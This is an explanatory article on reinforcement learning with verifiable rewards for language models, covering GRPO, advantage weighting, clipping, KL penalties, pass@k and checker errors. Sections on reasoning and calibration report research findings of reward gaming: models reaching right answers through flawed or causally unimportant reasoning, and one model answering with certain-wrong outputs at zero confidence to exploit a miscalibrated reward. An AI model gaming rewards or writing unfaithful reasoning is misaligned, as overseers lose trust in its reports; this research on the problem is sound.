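# Binary Verifiable Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models: Accuracy, Early Stability and the Detection of Collapse

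## How training with a right-or-wrong reward works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models on questions whose answers a computer program can check. The model answers a question several times, the program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is also an accuracy score. RLVR is used mainly for mathematics and programming, and it has become a standard part of building "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Some runs fail, leaving a model that repeats itself or has lost accuracy it once had.

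A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) use the reinforcement learning term *policy* for the model, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which training reshapes. This method doesn't require worked solutions, unlike supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts.

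### Origins

Reinforcement learning was first used in language-model training to fit models to human preferences. People compared answers, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and an algorithm named Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trained the language model to score well with it. PPO needs a third network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares answers to the same question with one another. That roughly halves the memory and compute of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). Rewards in DeepSeekMath still came from a learned model. The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) dates from November 2024, when *Tulu 3* (2024),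 an open training recipe, replaced the reward model with a checking function and kept PPO. Earlier work had used such signals, but only for mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then combined GRPO with rule-based rewards and trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without any example solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of checker errors, that the approach "now underpins most open reasoning models". In recent open models it is often one stage among several. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses GRPO to train specialist models and then distils them into a single model that learns to imitate them all, while *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) places an RLVR stage between supervised fine-tuning and distillation.

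### One training step, in order

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes the training setup for a coding model from the software company JetBrains. Each step begins with 256 prompts from a pool of about 260,000. The current model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which differ because sampling is random. Each answer is called a *rollout*, and the 16 answers to one prompt form a *group*.

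A program then checks the model's final answer. Developers tell the model where to put that answer so the program can find it. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics prompts, for instance, ask for it in a fixed format such as a box. The correctness reward depends only on the final answer, so a right answer reached through faulty working gets the same reward as one with a clean derivation.

Training next converts a group's rewards into *advantages*, signed weights that make an answer more likely if positive and less likely if negative. In GRPO, every token of an answer has the same advantage, because the reward arrives only at the end and does not show which steps helped. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer and then over answers, so a token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance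 and Tsinghua University, instead gives all tokens equal weight, as do Kojic and colleagues.

After the update, the new version of the model writes the next batch of answers, and the cycle repeats. The training data therefore change as the model changes. For example, once the model stops making a mistake, later batches no longer contain it.

### What the program checks

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes three kinds of check:

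- **A match against a known answer.** For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Tulu 3's checker takes the last number in the response and compares it with the answer key.
- **Execution.** The model writes a program, and the checker runs it against test cases with known results.
- **A constraint on the output.** One of the data sets in Mellum 2 asks for structured data, and a validator tests whether the response fits the required schema.

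Matching answers can be error-prone. In Gupta and Joshi's example, a checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The DAPO team avoided much of this problem by rewriting its questions so that every answer is an integer. For example, a problem whose solution has the form (a + √b)/c asks for a + b + c instead. Kojic and colleagues' system gives zero reward to a response that the checker cannot score, but tries again if the checking service itself is down, because otherwise an outage would count as a batch of wrong answers.

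The numbers used for pass and fail vary. DAPO uses +1 and −1, while Tulu 3 used 10 and 0; its developers chose the 10 from pilot runs and did not tune it further. Some systems called RLVR do not use a strictly binary reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero added a reward for correct formatting, weighted equally with the correctness reward, and Mellum 2 uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward for part of its coding data.

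### A group of eight, worked by hand

GRPO takes the reward of answer *i*, subtracts the mean reward μ of its group of *G* answers, and divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets three right. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of mean × (1 − mean), here √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The weights sum to zero over the group, because 3 × 1.29 equals 5 × 0.77 up to rounding.

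For a question on which a fraction *p* of answers succeed, Mroueh gives the general form of the advantage as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. With one success in eight, the correct answer gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. The rarer outcome always carries the larger weight per answer. If all eight rewards are equal, every numerator is zero, so the group contributes no advantage. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

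Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the advantages from depending on the scale of the reward. If the rewards are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the mean in the example becomes −0.25 and the standard deviation 0.968, but the advantages are still +1.29 and −0.77. Kojic and colleagues omit this division and compare each answer's reward with the mean reward of the *other* answers in its group. In the example, a correct answer then gets 1 − 2/7 = +0.71 and a wrong one 0 − 3/7 = −0.43. Training still favors correct answers over wrong ones, but rare outcomes get less extra weight.

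### Two brakes on the update: clipping and the KL penalty

Many systems use each batch of sampled answers for several updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. *Clipping* limits how much the training objective can improve by widening that difference. It uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the answer was sampled. With the common setting ε = 0.2, training stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct answer once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops pushing down the probability of a token in a wrong answer once its ratio falls below 0.8.

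The upper limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. In DAPO's example, the limit is 1.2, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient. A token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which is more than any probability can be, so the limit never constrains it. DAPO therefore raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8, and Mellum 2 uses the same values. Clipping does nothing on the first update after sampling, because every ratio is then 1. DeepSeekMath made only one update per round, so its training was effectively unclipped.

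The *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own output, where π is the policy's probability and π_ref the reference model's. GRPO estimates this token by token as ρ − log ρ − 1, with ρ = π_ref/π. The estimate is zero when the two models agree. For a token twice as likely under the policy as under the reference, ρ is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. The trainer multiplies the estimate by a coefficient β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

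The value of β fell from 0.04 in DeepSeekMath to 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. DAPO dropped the KL term, on the ground that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. Kojic and colleagues also set β to zero and say that large open systems have converged on leaving the term out. The argument for keeping it is that it protects abilities the reward does not measure. In Tulu 3's experiments, a larger divergence typically went with lower average scores across the whole benchmark set, even though the training aimed to improve particular skills.

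### Entropy, pass@1 and pass@k

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At one position it is −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary, and training logs usually show an average over many positions. If one token has all the probability, entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69 and a 90/10 split gives 0.33. Low entropy means that repeated samples will be much alike, but it doesn't indicate whether they are right.

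*Pass@1* is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Evaluators estimate it by sampling many answers to each question and averaging the results. DAPO's "avg@32" on AIME, for example, averages over 32 repetitions. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct. If each sample has probability *p* of being correct, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The question in the example, with p = 0.375, therefore has a pass@4 of 85% and a pass@8 of 98%.

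Over a set of questions, average pass@1 does not determine average pass@8. Suppose a model solves one question 75% of the time and never solves another. Average pass@1 is again 37.5%, but average pass@8 is only 50%, because more samples don't help on the second question. Majority voting is a different measure that takes the most frequent answer among the samples, without knowing which is right. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

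### What counts as a step, and as early

DeepSeek-R1 defines a training step as one update of the policy. Each step used 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions. The system generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the full run of 10,400 steps took 650 rounds of sampling. DAPO also sampled 8,192 answers per round and made 16 updates from them, but it gives its training settings in "rollout steps", each of which covers a whole round and so equals 16 of DeepSeek-R1's steps. However, it plots its main accuracy curve against gradient updates.

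| Run | Unit | Answers per unit | Answers after 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | policy update | 512 | 51,200 |
| Kojic and colleagues | training step | 4,096 | 409,600 |
| *DAPO* | rollout step | 8,192 | 819,200 |

Small projects fall far below this range. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trains on 64 answers per step, so 100 of its steps use fewer answers than one rollout step of DAPO. The number of updates per round can also vary within a single recipe. In *RLEP* (2025), a round of 512 samples feeds either 16 or eight updates, depending on the mini-batch size. Tulu 3 counts in episodes, one per sampled answer. Its default of 100,000 episodes makes about 446 batches of 224, with four passes over each batch.

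*Early training* means the first few dozen to few hundred updates. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 300 updates were about 3% of the run. Mellum 2's reasoning variant trained for only 100 steps, so its whole run counts as early by this definition, even though it used as many answers as the first 800 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Step counts are therefore hard to compare without the batch size and group size.

Comparing runs with different batch sizes by total answers is fairer than comparing them by updates, within limits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, call comparison at equal numbers of updates "inappropriate", because the run with the larger batch has seen more data. They trained one 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics, using eight answers per question, and varied the number of questions per update from 64 to 4,096.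 When the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size, the curves of accuracy against total answers nearly coincided up to 1,024 questions per update, but not at 2,048 or 4,096. When the learning rate was left unchanged, doubling the batch size raised the number of answers needed to reach the same accuracy by 67%.

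## How a binary reward measures accuracy

With a reward of 1 or 0, average reward equals accuracy because a sampled answer that is correct with probability *p* has an expected reward of

$$1 \times p + 0 \times (1-p) = p$$

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that *p* also determines the rest of the reward's distribution, including its variance, p(1 − p). Averaging *p* over questions gives pass@1. Using reward values other than 1 and 0 only changes the scale of the average reward. At 60% accuracy, the average is 0.2 with rewards of +1 and −1, and 6 with rewards of 10 and 0.

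Training software estimates *p* from samples. With *n* answers to one question, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For eight answers and p = 0.375, that is 17 percentage points, so they give only a rough idea of how hard the question is. The average over a batch of 4,096 answers has a standard error below one percentage point as an estimate of accuracy on that batch's questions, but the logged accuracy curve also moves because each batch contains different questions. The curve shows accuracy on the training questions, and "correct" means only that the checker passed the answer.

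### From the average to the gradient

To raise *p*, training needs a direction in which to change the model's parameters. The *score vector* of an answer *y* is ∇log π(y), the direction that increases the answer's log-probability fastest. Since *p* is the sum of the probabilities of all correct answers, and the gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the score vector,

$$\nabla p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = p\,g^{+}$$

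Here g⁺ is the average score vector of the correct answers, and g⁻ is the same average for the wrong ones. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero: p g⁺ + (1 − p) g⁻ = 0. Subtracting *p* times this zero from p g⁺ gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(g^{+} - g^{-})$$

Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, call the difference g⁺ − g⁻ the *Gradient Gap*. Moving the parameters along it makes correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones. The factor in front, p(1 − p), is the variance of the reward, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.01 or 0.99. Suk and Duan assume that score vectors have bounded length, so the gap is also bounded and the gradient must approach zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A sample contains hardly any correct answers to reinforce at 1% success, and hardly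 any wrong ones to compare them with at 99%.

A model with a single parameter θ shows the effect. It answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score of a correct answer is then 1 − p and that of a wrong one is −p, so the two scores differ by 1 at every p, and the gradient is exactly p(1 − p). With a learning rate of 1, an update adds 0.25 to θ when p = 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p = 0.01.

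In this model θ equals log(p/(1 − p)), the *log-odds* of success. Log-odds are a natural scale for larger models too, because the Gradient Gap is the gradient of the log-odds. This follows from dividing the identity above by p(1 − p). Suk and Duan prove that a small update changes the log-odds by approximately the step size times the gap's component along the update direction. The error grows with the square of the step size, and steps that are too large can reduce accuracy.

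Suppose each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Accuracy then rises from 1% to 10% in 24 updates, to 50% in another 22, to 90% in another 22, and to 99% in another 24. The accuracy curve is S-shaped even though log-odds rise steadily, so a flat start does not by itself mean the model is not learning. If accuracy is exactly 0, however, there are no correct answers to reinforce. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, stress that no refinement of the algorithm helps if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer.

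### Which function of p each algorithm maximises

Davis and Recht's main result is that the weights an algorithm gives to the *M* answers it samples for a question determine an increasing function *h*, and that the average update follows the gradient of h(p). By the chain rule this gradient is h′(p)∇p, so the slope h′(p) is the weight on the question's gradient, ∇p.

- **REINFORCE**, which Williams published in 1992, gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers 0. It maximises *p* itself, with a slope of 1 everywhere.
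- **Rejection sampling** discards the wrong answers and averages the score vectors of the correct ones. That average is g⁺, which equals ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. The match is exact if the algorithm keeps sampling until it has enough correct answers, and approximate if it stops after *M* answers and skips questions without a success.
- **GRPO** subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean leaves the direction of the average update unchanged, because score vectors average to zero. Dividing turns ∇p into ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

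*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also derives the arcsine function and identifies it as the variance-stabilising transform for proportions. On that scale, the sampling noise in an estimated success rate is about the same at every *p*.

The table gives the slopes. Figures in brackets apply Davis and Recht's finite-sample formulas to eight answers per question.

| *p* | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
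|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 (7.7) | 10 (2.6) |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 (5.7) | 3.3 (2.3) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 (2.0) | 2 (1.9) |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 (1.1) | 3.3 (2.3) |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0 (1.0) | 10 (2.6) |

Rejection sampling gives more weight to hard questions, while GRPO gives more weight to both hard and easy questions than to those of medium difficulty. These weights multiply ∇p, which is itself small when p is near 0 or 1. If two questions have the same Gradient Gap, the update for one with p = 0.1 is 36% as strong as for one with p = 0.5 under REINFORCE, 60% under GRPO and 180% under rejection sampling's logarithmic objective. GRPO therefore reduces the loss of signal near 0 and 1 but doesn't eliminate it.

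The bracketed figures show how much of this holds in practice. With eight answers, GRPO's slope can't exceed √7, or about 2.6, however rare success is, because most groups for a very hard question contain no successes and contribute nothing. Sampling more answers per question therefore reduces noise and also moves the function that GRPO and rejection sampling maximise closer to its limiting form.

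Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to *p* itself. On a single question, every increasing function of *p* is highest where *p* is highest, and a model that could answer every question perfectly would maximise all of them at once. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where the better loss depends on the task. But real models share their parameters among questions, and training stops well before they answer every question perfectly, so the way a function weights the questions can affect which ones a model learns.

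*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with a method named MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with three correct answers, each correct one gets (1 − 0.375)/0.375 = +1.67 and each wrong one −1. With a single correct answer, it gets +7. The slope approaches 1/p as the number of answers grows, so the target is log p. There is a neat way to see what that target adds:

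$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

REINFORCE keeps only the first term of this sum, pass@1, while the logarithm also gives credit for solving a question within several attempts.

A small network was trained on a million generated mazes for 9,000 steps of 256 mazes each. GRPO with 128 answers per maze ended below MaxRL with 16. On mathematics, with Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (1,000 steps, 256 questions per step, 16 answers each), MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's, and its pass@k was higher. MaxRL was slower at first on GSM8K with a 360-million-parameter model, where GRPO peaked after about 10 passes over the data and MaxRL overtook it only at about 30. These results come from MaxRL's own developers and from fairly small models, but they suggest that the choice of function has practical effects that the single-question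 argument does not capture.

### How the KL penalty limits accuracy

With a KL penalty, the objective becomes expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the best possible policy for a binary reward. It multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), leaves wrong answers alone, and rescales so that the total is 1. The odds of success therefore rise by a factor of e^(1/β), and

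$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The accuracy that a given β produces therefore depends on the model's starting accuracy. Suppose the target is 90%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. A model that starts at 10% has log-odds of −2.2 and needs an increase of 4.4, which requires a β of about 0.23. A model that starts at 50% needs an increase of only 2.2, so a β of about 0.45 is enough. Dymetman suggests choosing the target accuracy first and deriving β from it, which requires an estimate of the starting accuracy.

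The formula also gives the minimum divergence needed to reach a target accuracy. For one question, going from 10% to 90% requires at least 1.76 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms), while going from 50% to 90% requires at least 0.37. Reaching perfect accuracy from 10% requires at least 2.30 nats, because the minimum for perfect accuracy is −log p_ref. At the β of 0.001 that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used, the log-odds would rise by 1,000 under the formula, so a penalty of that size barely limits accuracy. Without a penalty, many different policies achieve a perfect score, including some that always give the same answer.

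GRPO behaves differently because it divides by the standard deviation. Mroueh analyses it as a series of rounds, each of which computes advantages from the previous policy and then finds the best policy under the penalty. GRPO's weights of √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), whereas plain rewards differ by 1. Leaving out the small constant that prevents division by zero, Mroueh's recurrence for the success probability is

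$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}$$

With a reference success rate of 0.2 and β = 1, the log-odds start at −1.39 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The first round adds 1/0.4 = 2.5 to the log-odds, which raises the success rate to 0.75. The standard deviation is then 0.43, so the second round adds only 2.32 to the reference log-odds, which gives 0.72. The third round gives 0.70, and the success rate settles near 0.68. Accuracy falls after the first round even though training has not failed, because GRPO's weights shrink as the rewards become more mixed, while the penalty is still measured against the original model.

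The plain formula gives only 0.40 for the same start and β. The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is never above 0.5, so dividing by it, as GRPO does, at least doubles the increase in log-odds. The end point can also change abruptly with β. At β = 0.5, the recurrence goes from 0.2 to 0.97 in one round and to practically 1 in the next. Mroueh proves that every fixed point of the recurrence lies above the reference success rate if that rate is strictly between 0 and 1. There may be several fixed points, and 1 is almost always one of them.

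Mroueh's analysis relies on removing clipping and assuming that each round optimises exactly over all probability distributions, as if training could set the success rate of each question independently. In practice, training updates a network's shared parameters with gradient steps estimated from a finite sample. Mroueh shows that the success rate still ends near the predicted value if the accumulated error stays small.

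His experiment suggests that this error can be large. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for one pass with 16 answers per question and β = 0.1, then drew 50 answers to each of 1,319 test questions. Average success rose from 21% to 37.5%. At that β, the recurrence adds at least 20 to the log-odds, enough to raise a question's success rate from one in a million to above 99%. The comparison is loose because the theory describes training questions, not test questions. Individual trajectories fit the theory better. The success rate rose quickly to 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on those where it started at zero. The recurrence helps explain such patterns but is a poor predictor of how accurate a given run will become.

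### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Because the reward depends only on the final answer, it can also reinforce bad reasoning. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model compares the forces in two pairs of magnets. It wrongly treats two facing south poles as attracting each other but still picks the correct option, so training reinforces the mistaken physics along with the choice.

Researchers dispute whether this matters on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that answer-only rewards favor sound reasoning anyway. Their theorem assumes "logical coherence", meaning that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Under this assumption, if groups are large and contain both right and wrong answers, responses with sound reasoning have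 a positive expected advantage in GRPO and responses with unsound reasoning have a negative one.

Suppose half of a model's responses reason soundly and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are right 30% of the time. Overall accuracy is 60%, and the standard deviation is 0.49. The average advantage is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.49 = +0.61 for sound reasoning and −0.61 for unsound reasoning. But an unsound response that happens to be right still gets +0.82, the same as a correct response with sound reasoning. The theorem applies only to averages, and it depends entirely on sound reasoning being right more often. If a shortcut reaches the right answer more reliably than careful work, the signs reverse. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases from pretraining could have this effect.

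They also propose a measure called CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and correct working. CoT stands for *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes before its answer. Checking so many solutions by hand was impractical, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each one several times. They compared results under three rules, which counted the working as correct if any, most or all of the verdicts were positive. They also checked some of the model's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

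The main comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model catches up as the number of samples grows and sometimes overtakes the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stays ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The difference is less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there is no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. As far as the judge can be trusted, much of the base model's success on AIME with many samples therefore seems to come from correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning.

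In their own training run, Wen and colleagues reproduced the DAPO recipe and reached about 44% on AIME 2024, short of the more than 50% that DAPO reported. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the start. After 180 rollout steps, however, a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning, even though accuracy on the easier training questions was close to 100%. Such flaws can persist because, by the gradient identity, p(1 − p) is close to zero once nearly every answer passes, so the reward does very little to change how the model reasons.

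Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found less encouraging results on 40 puzzle-like tasks. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and two measures:

- *Causal importance* measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full text.
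- *Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning is enough to determine an answer. A second model received the reasoning with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without it, and the researchers checked whether it answered the same way.

RLVR improved accuracy, but the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning gained about as much accuracy, so the reasoning contributed little to the gain. Rewarding the two properties alongside correctness improved them without reducing final accuracy.

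In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), RLVR raised a multimodal model's average answer accuracy on five benchmarks but did not change the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning. That share was 47.4%, compared with 54.7% for a method that also ranked correct answers by the quality of their reasoning.

These findings are compatible, because the studies measure different properties on different tasks. AIME problems are hard to solve without working through them, so sound reasoning is much more likely to produce the right answer. A small model can learn to solve many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles without using its written reasoning, and rewarding the answer is then unlikely to improve that reasoning. Average reward remains a good measure of how often answers are right, but it is a weaker measure of reasoning quality when a task can easily be solved without the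 reasoning.

### Guesses and confident errors

A lucky guess earns the same reward as a justified answer. On a question with four options, random guessing has an expected reward of 0.25, while "I don't know" earns 0 because it does not match the answer key. Any attempt with some chance of success therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining. This is also true with rewards of +1 and −1, as long as an abstention counts as wrong. The reward is still measuring accuracy correctly, since ordinary accuracy scores do not distinguish between answers the model knew and answers it guessed.

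*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses an alternative from Kalai and colleagues that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer gets −3. A random guess among four options then has an expected reward of 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2, and answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

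Stated confidence raises a similar problem. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and also reports how sure it is. Under a 0/1 reward, its expected reward is 0.6 whether it reports 60% or 95%, and an error made with great confidence costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². The expected reward works out as

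$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 60%, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average and reporting 95% earns 0.24. When the confidence is honest, the average reward also increases with the chance of success, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some of the relevant paragraphs from many examples, so uncertainty was appropriate. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

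| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other data sets | Calibration error on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the 0/1 reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37. This seems to be because the model's accuracy rose while its excessive confidence stayed the same. Its calibration error matched the share of questions it got wrong, which was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other data sets, as expected from a model that always claims near-certainty. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

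One weakness of this comparison is that the model with the 0/1 reward never had to state a confidence during training. Tan and colleagues asked all their models for a confidence during training, which addresses this weakness. They compared eight reward schemes that give no incentive to answer wrongly, using three small models on mathematics and HotpotQA questions. Models with the correctness-only reward tended to be the most overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one mathematics set, where many badly formatted responses distorted the results. In theory, this reward favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. Because it penalizes neither, it probably leaves in place the overconfidence that language models already have.

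Adding a confidence term to the reward can lower accuracy if the term is weighted too heavily. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that has a 30% chance of success and reports 30% confidence expects a reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12. It can get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Tan and colleagues observed this behavior in Qwen2.5-3B. On the hard questions in their modified HotpotQA set, accuracy was 21.0% with the correctness-only reward and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. On the easy questions, it dropped from 62.7% to 53.0%. On one mathematics set, it fell to almost zero, and some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the Brier penalty at its normal weight, accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only reward.

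When the reward includes a confidence term, even a sound one, average reward no longer equals accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time on a question has an average reward of 0.36. Better calibration can also raise a model's average reward without changing its accuracy, so anyone training with such a reward has to log accuracy separately.

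## When the checker is wrong or missing

Average reward equals accuracy only as far as the checker is right, and checkers err in two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that passes. A *false negative* is a correct answer that fails. Let f⁺ be the share of wrong answers that pass and f⁻ the share of correct answers that fail. The average reward *q* is then

$$q = (1-f^{-})\,p + f^{+}(1-p) = f^{+} + J\,p, \qquad J = 1 - f^{+} - f^{-}$$

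Subtracting the group mean removes the constant f⁺. If the error rates stay fixed while the model changes, the gradient of the average reward is J∇p, the true gradient multiplied by J. J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones.

### A worked case at 1% accuracy

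Suppose a model early in training is right 1% of the time, and its checker has a 2% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker passes 90 of the 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. So 69% of the 288 rewarded answers are wrong, and the logged accuracy is 2.9%, nearly three times the true figure.

J is still 0.88, and the expected update still makes correct answers more likely. A correct answer receives an average reward of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.02. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.029 leaves +0.87 for a correct answer and −0.009 for a wrong one. If the errors are random, a given wrong answer passes only one time in fifty, so its probability falls on average even though training sometimes reinforces it.

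Individual updates are much less reliable than the average. With eight answers per question, about 21% of groups contain a reward, but only 7% contain a correct answer that passed. In the other 14% of groups, the update reinforces only wrong answers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the signal further. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)). At 1% accuracy, the gap is 10.1 with a perfect checker and about half that, 5.3, with this one. At 50% accuracy, the same checker would preserve 88% of the gap. A few false positives therefore weaken the signal most when correct answers are rare.

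### Learning, drift or decline

Rad and colleagues model each question as a contest between correct and incorrect kinds of answer. In the simplest version, with one of each, the success probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Accuracy rises towards 1 if J is above 0, drifts without direction at 0 and falls towards 0 if J is negative. Rad and colleagues sum this up by saying that noise affects the rate of learning and not its fate.

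The prediction holds under fairly strict conditions. The checker's chance of error must depend only on whether the answer is right. The model must start with some correct and some incorrect answers. Steps must be small, and the equation describes the average over many samples. It also leaves out the KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that with this penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

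Even without a penalty, how fast the error shrinks can matter a great deal in a finite run. With a perfect checker, the remaining error eventually shrinks as 1/t², so cutting it to a tenth takes about three times as many steps. With any false negatives, it shrinks as 1/t, and the same reduction takes ten times as many steps.

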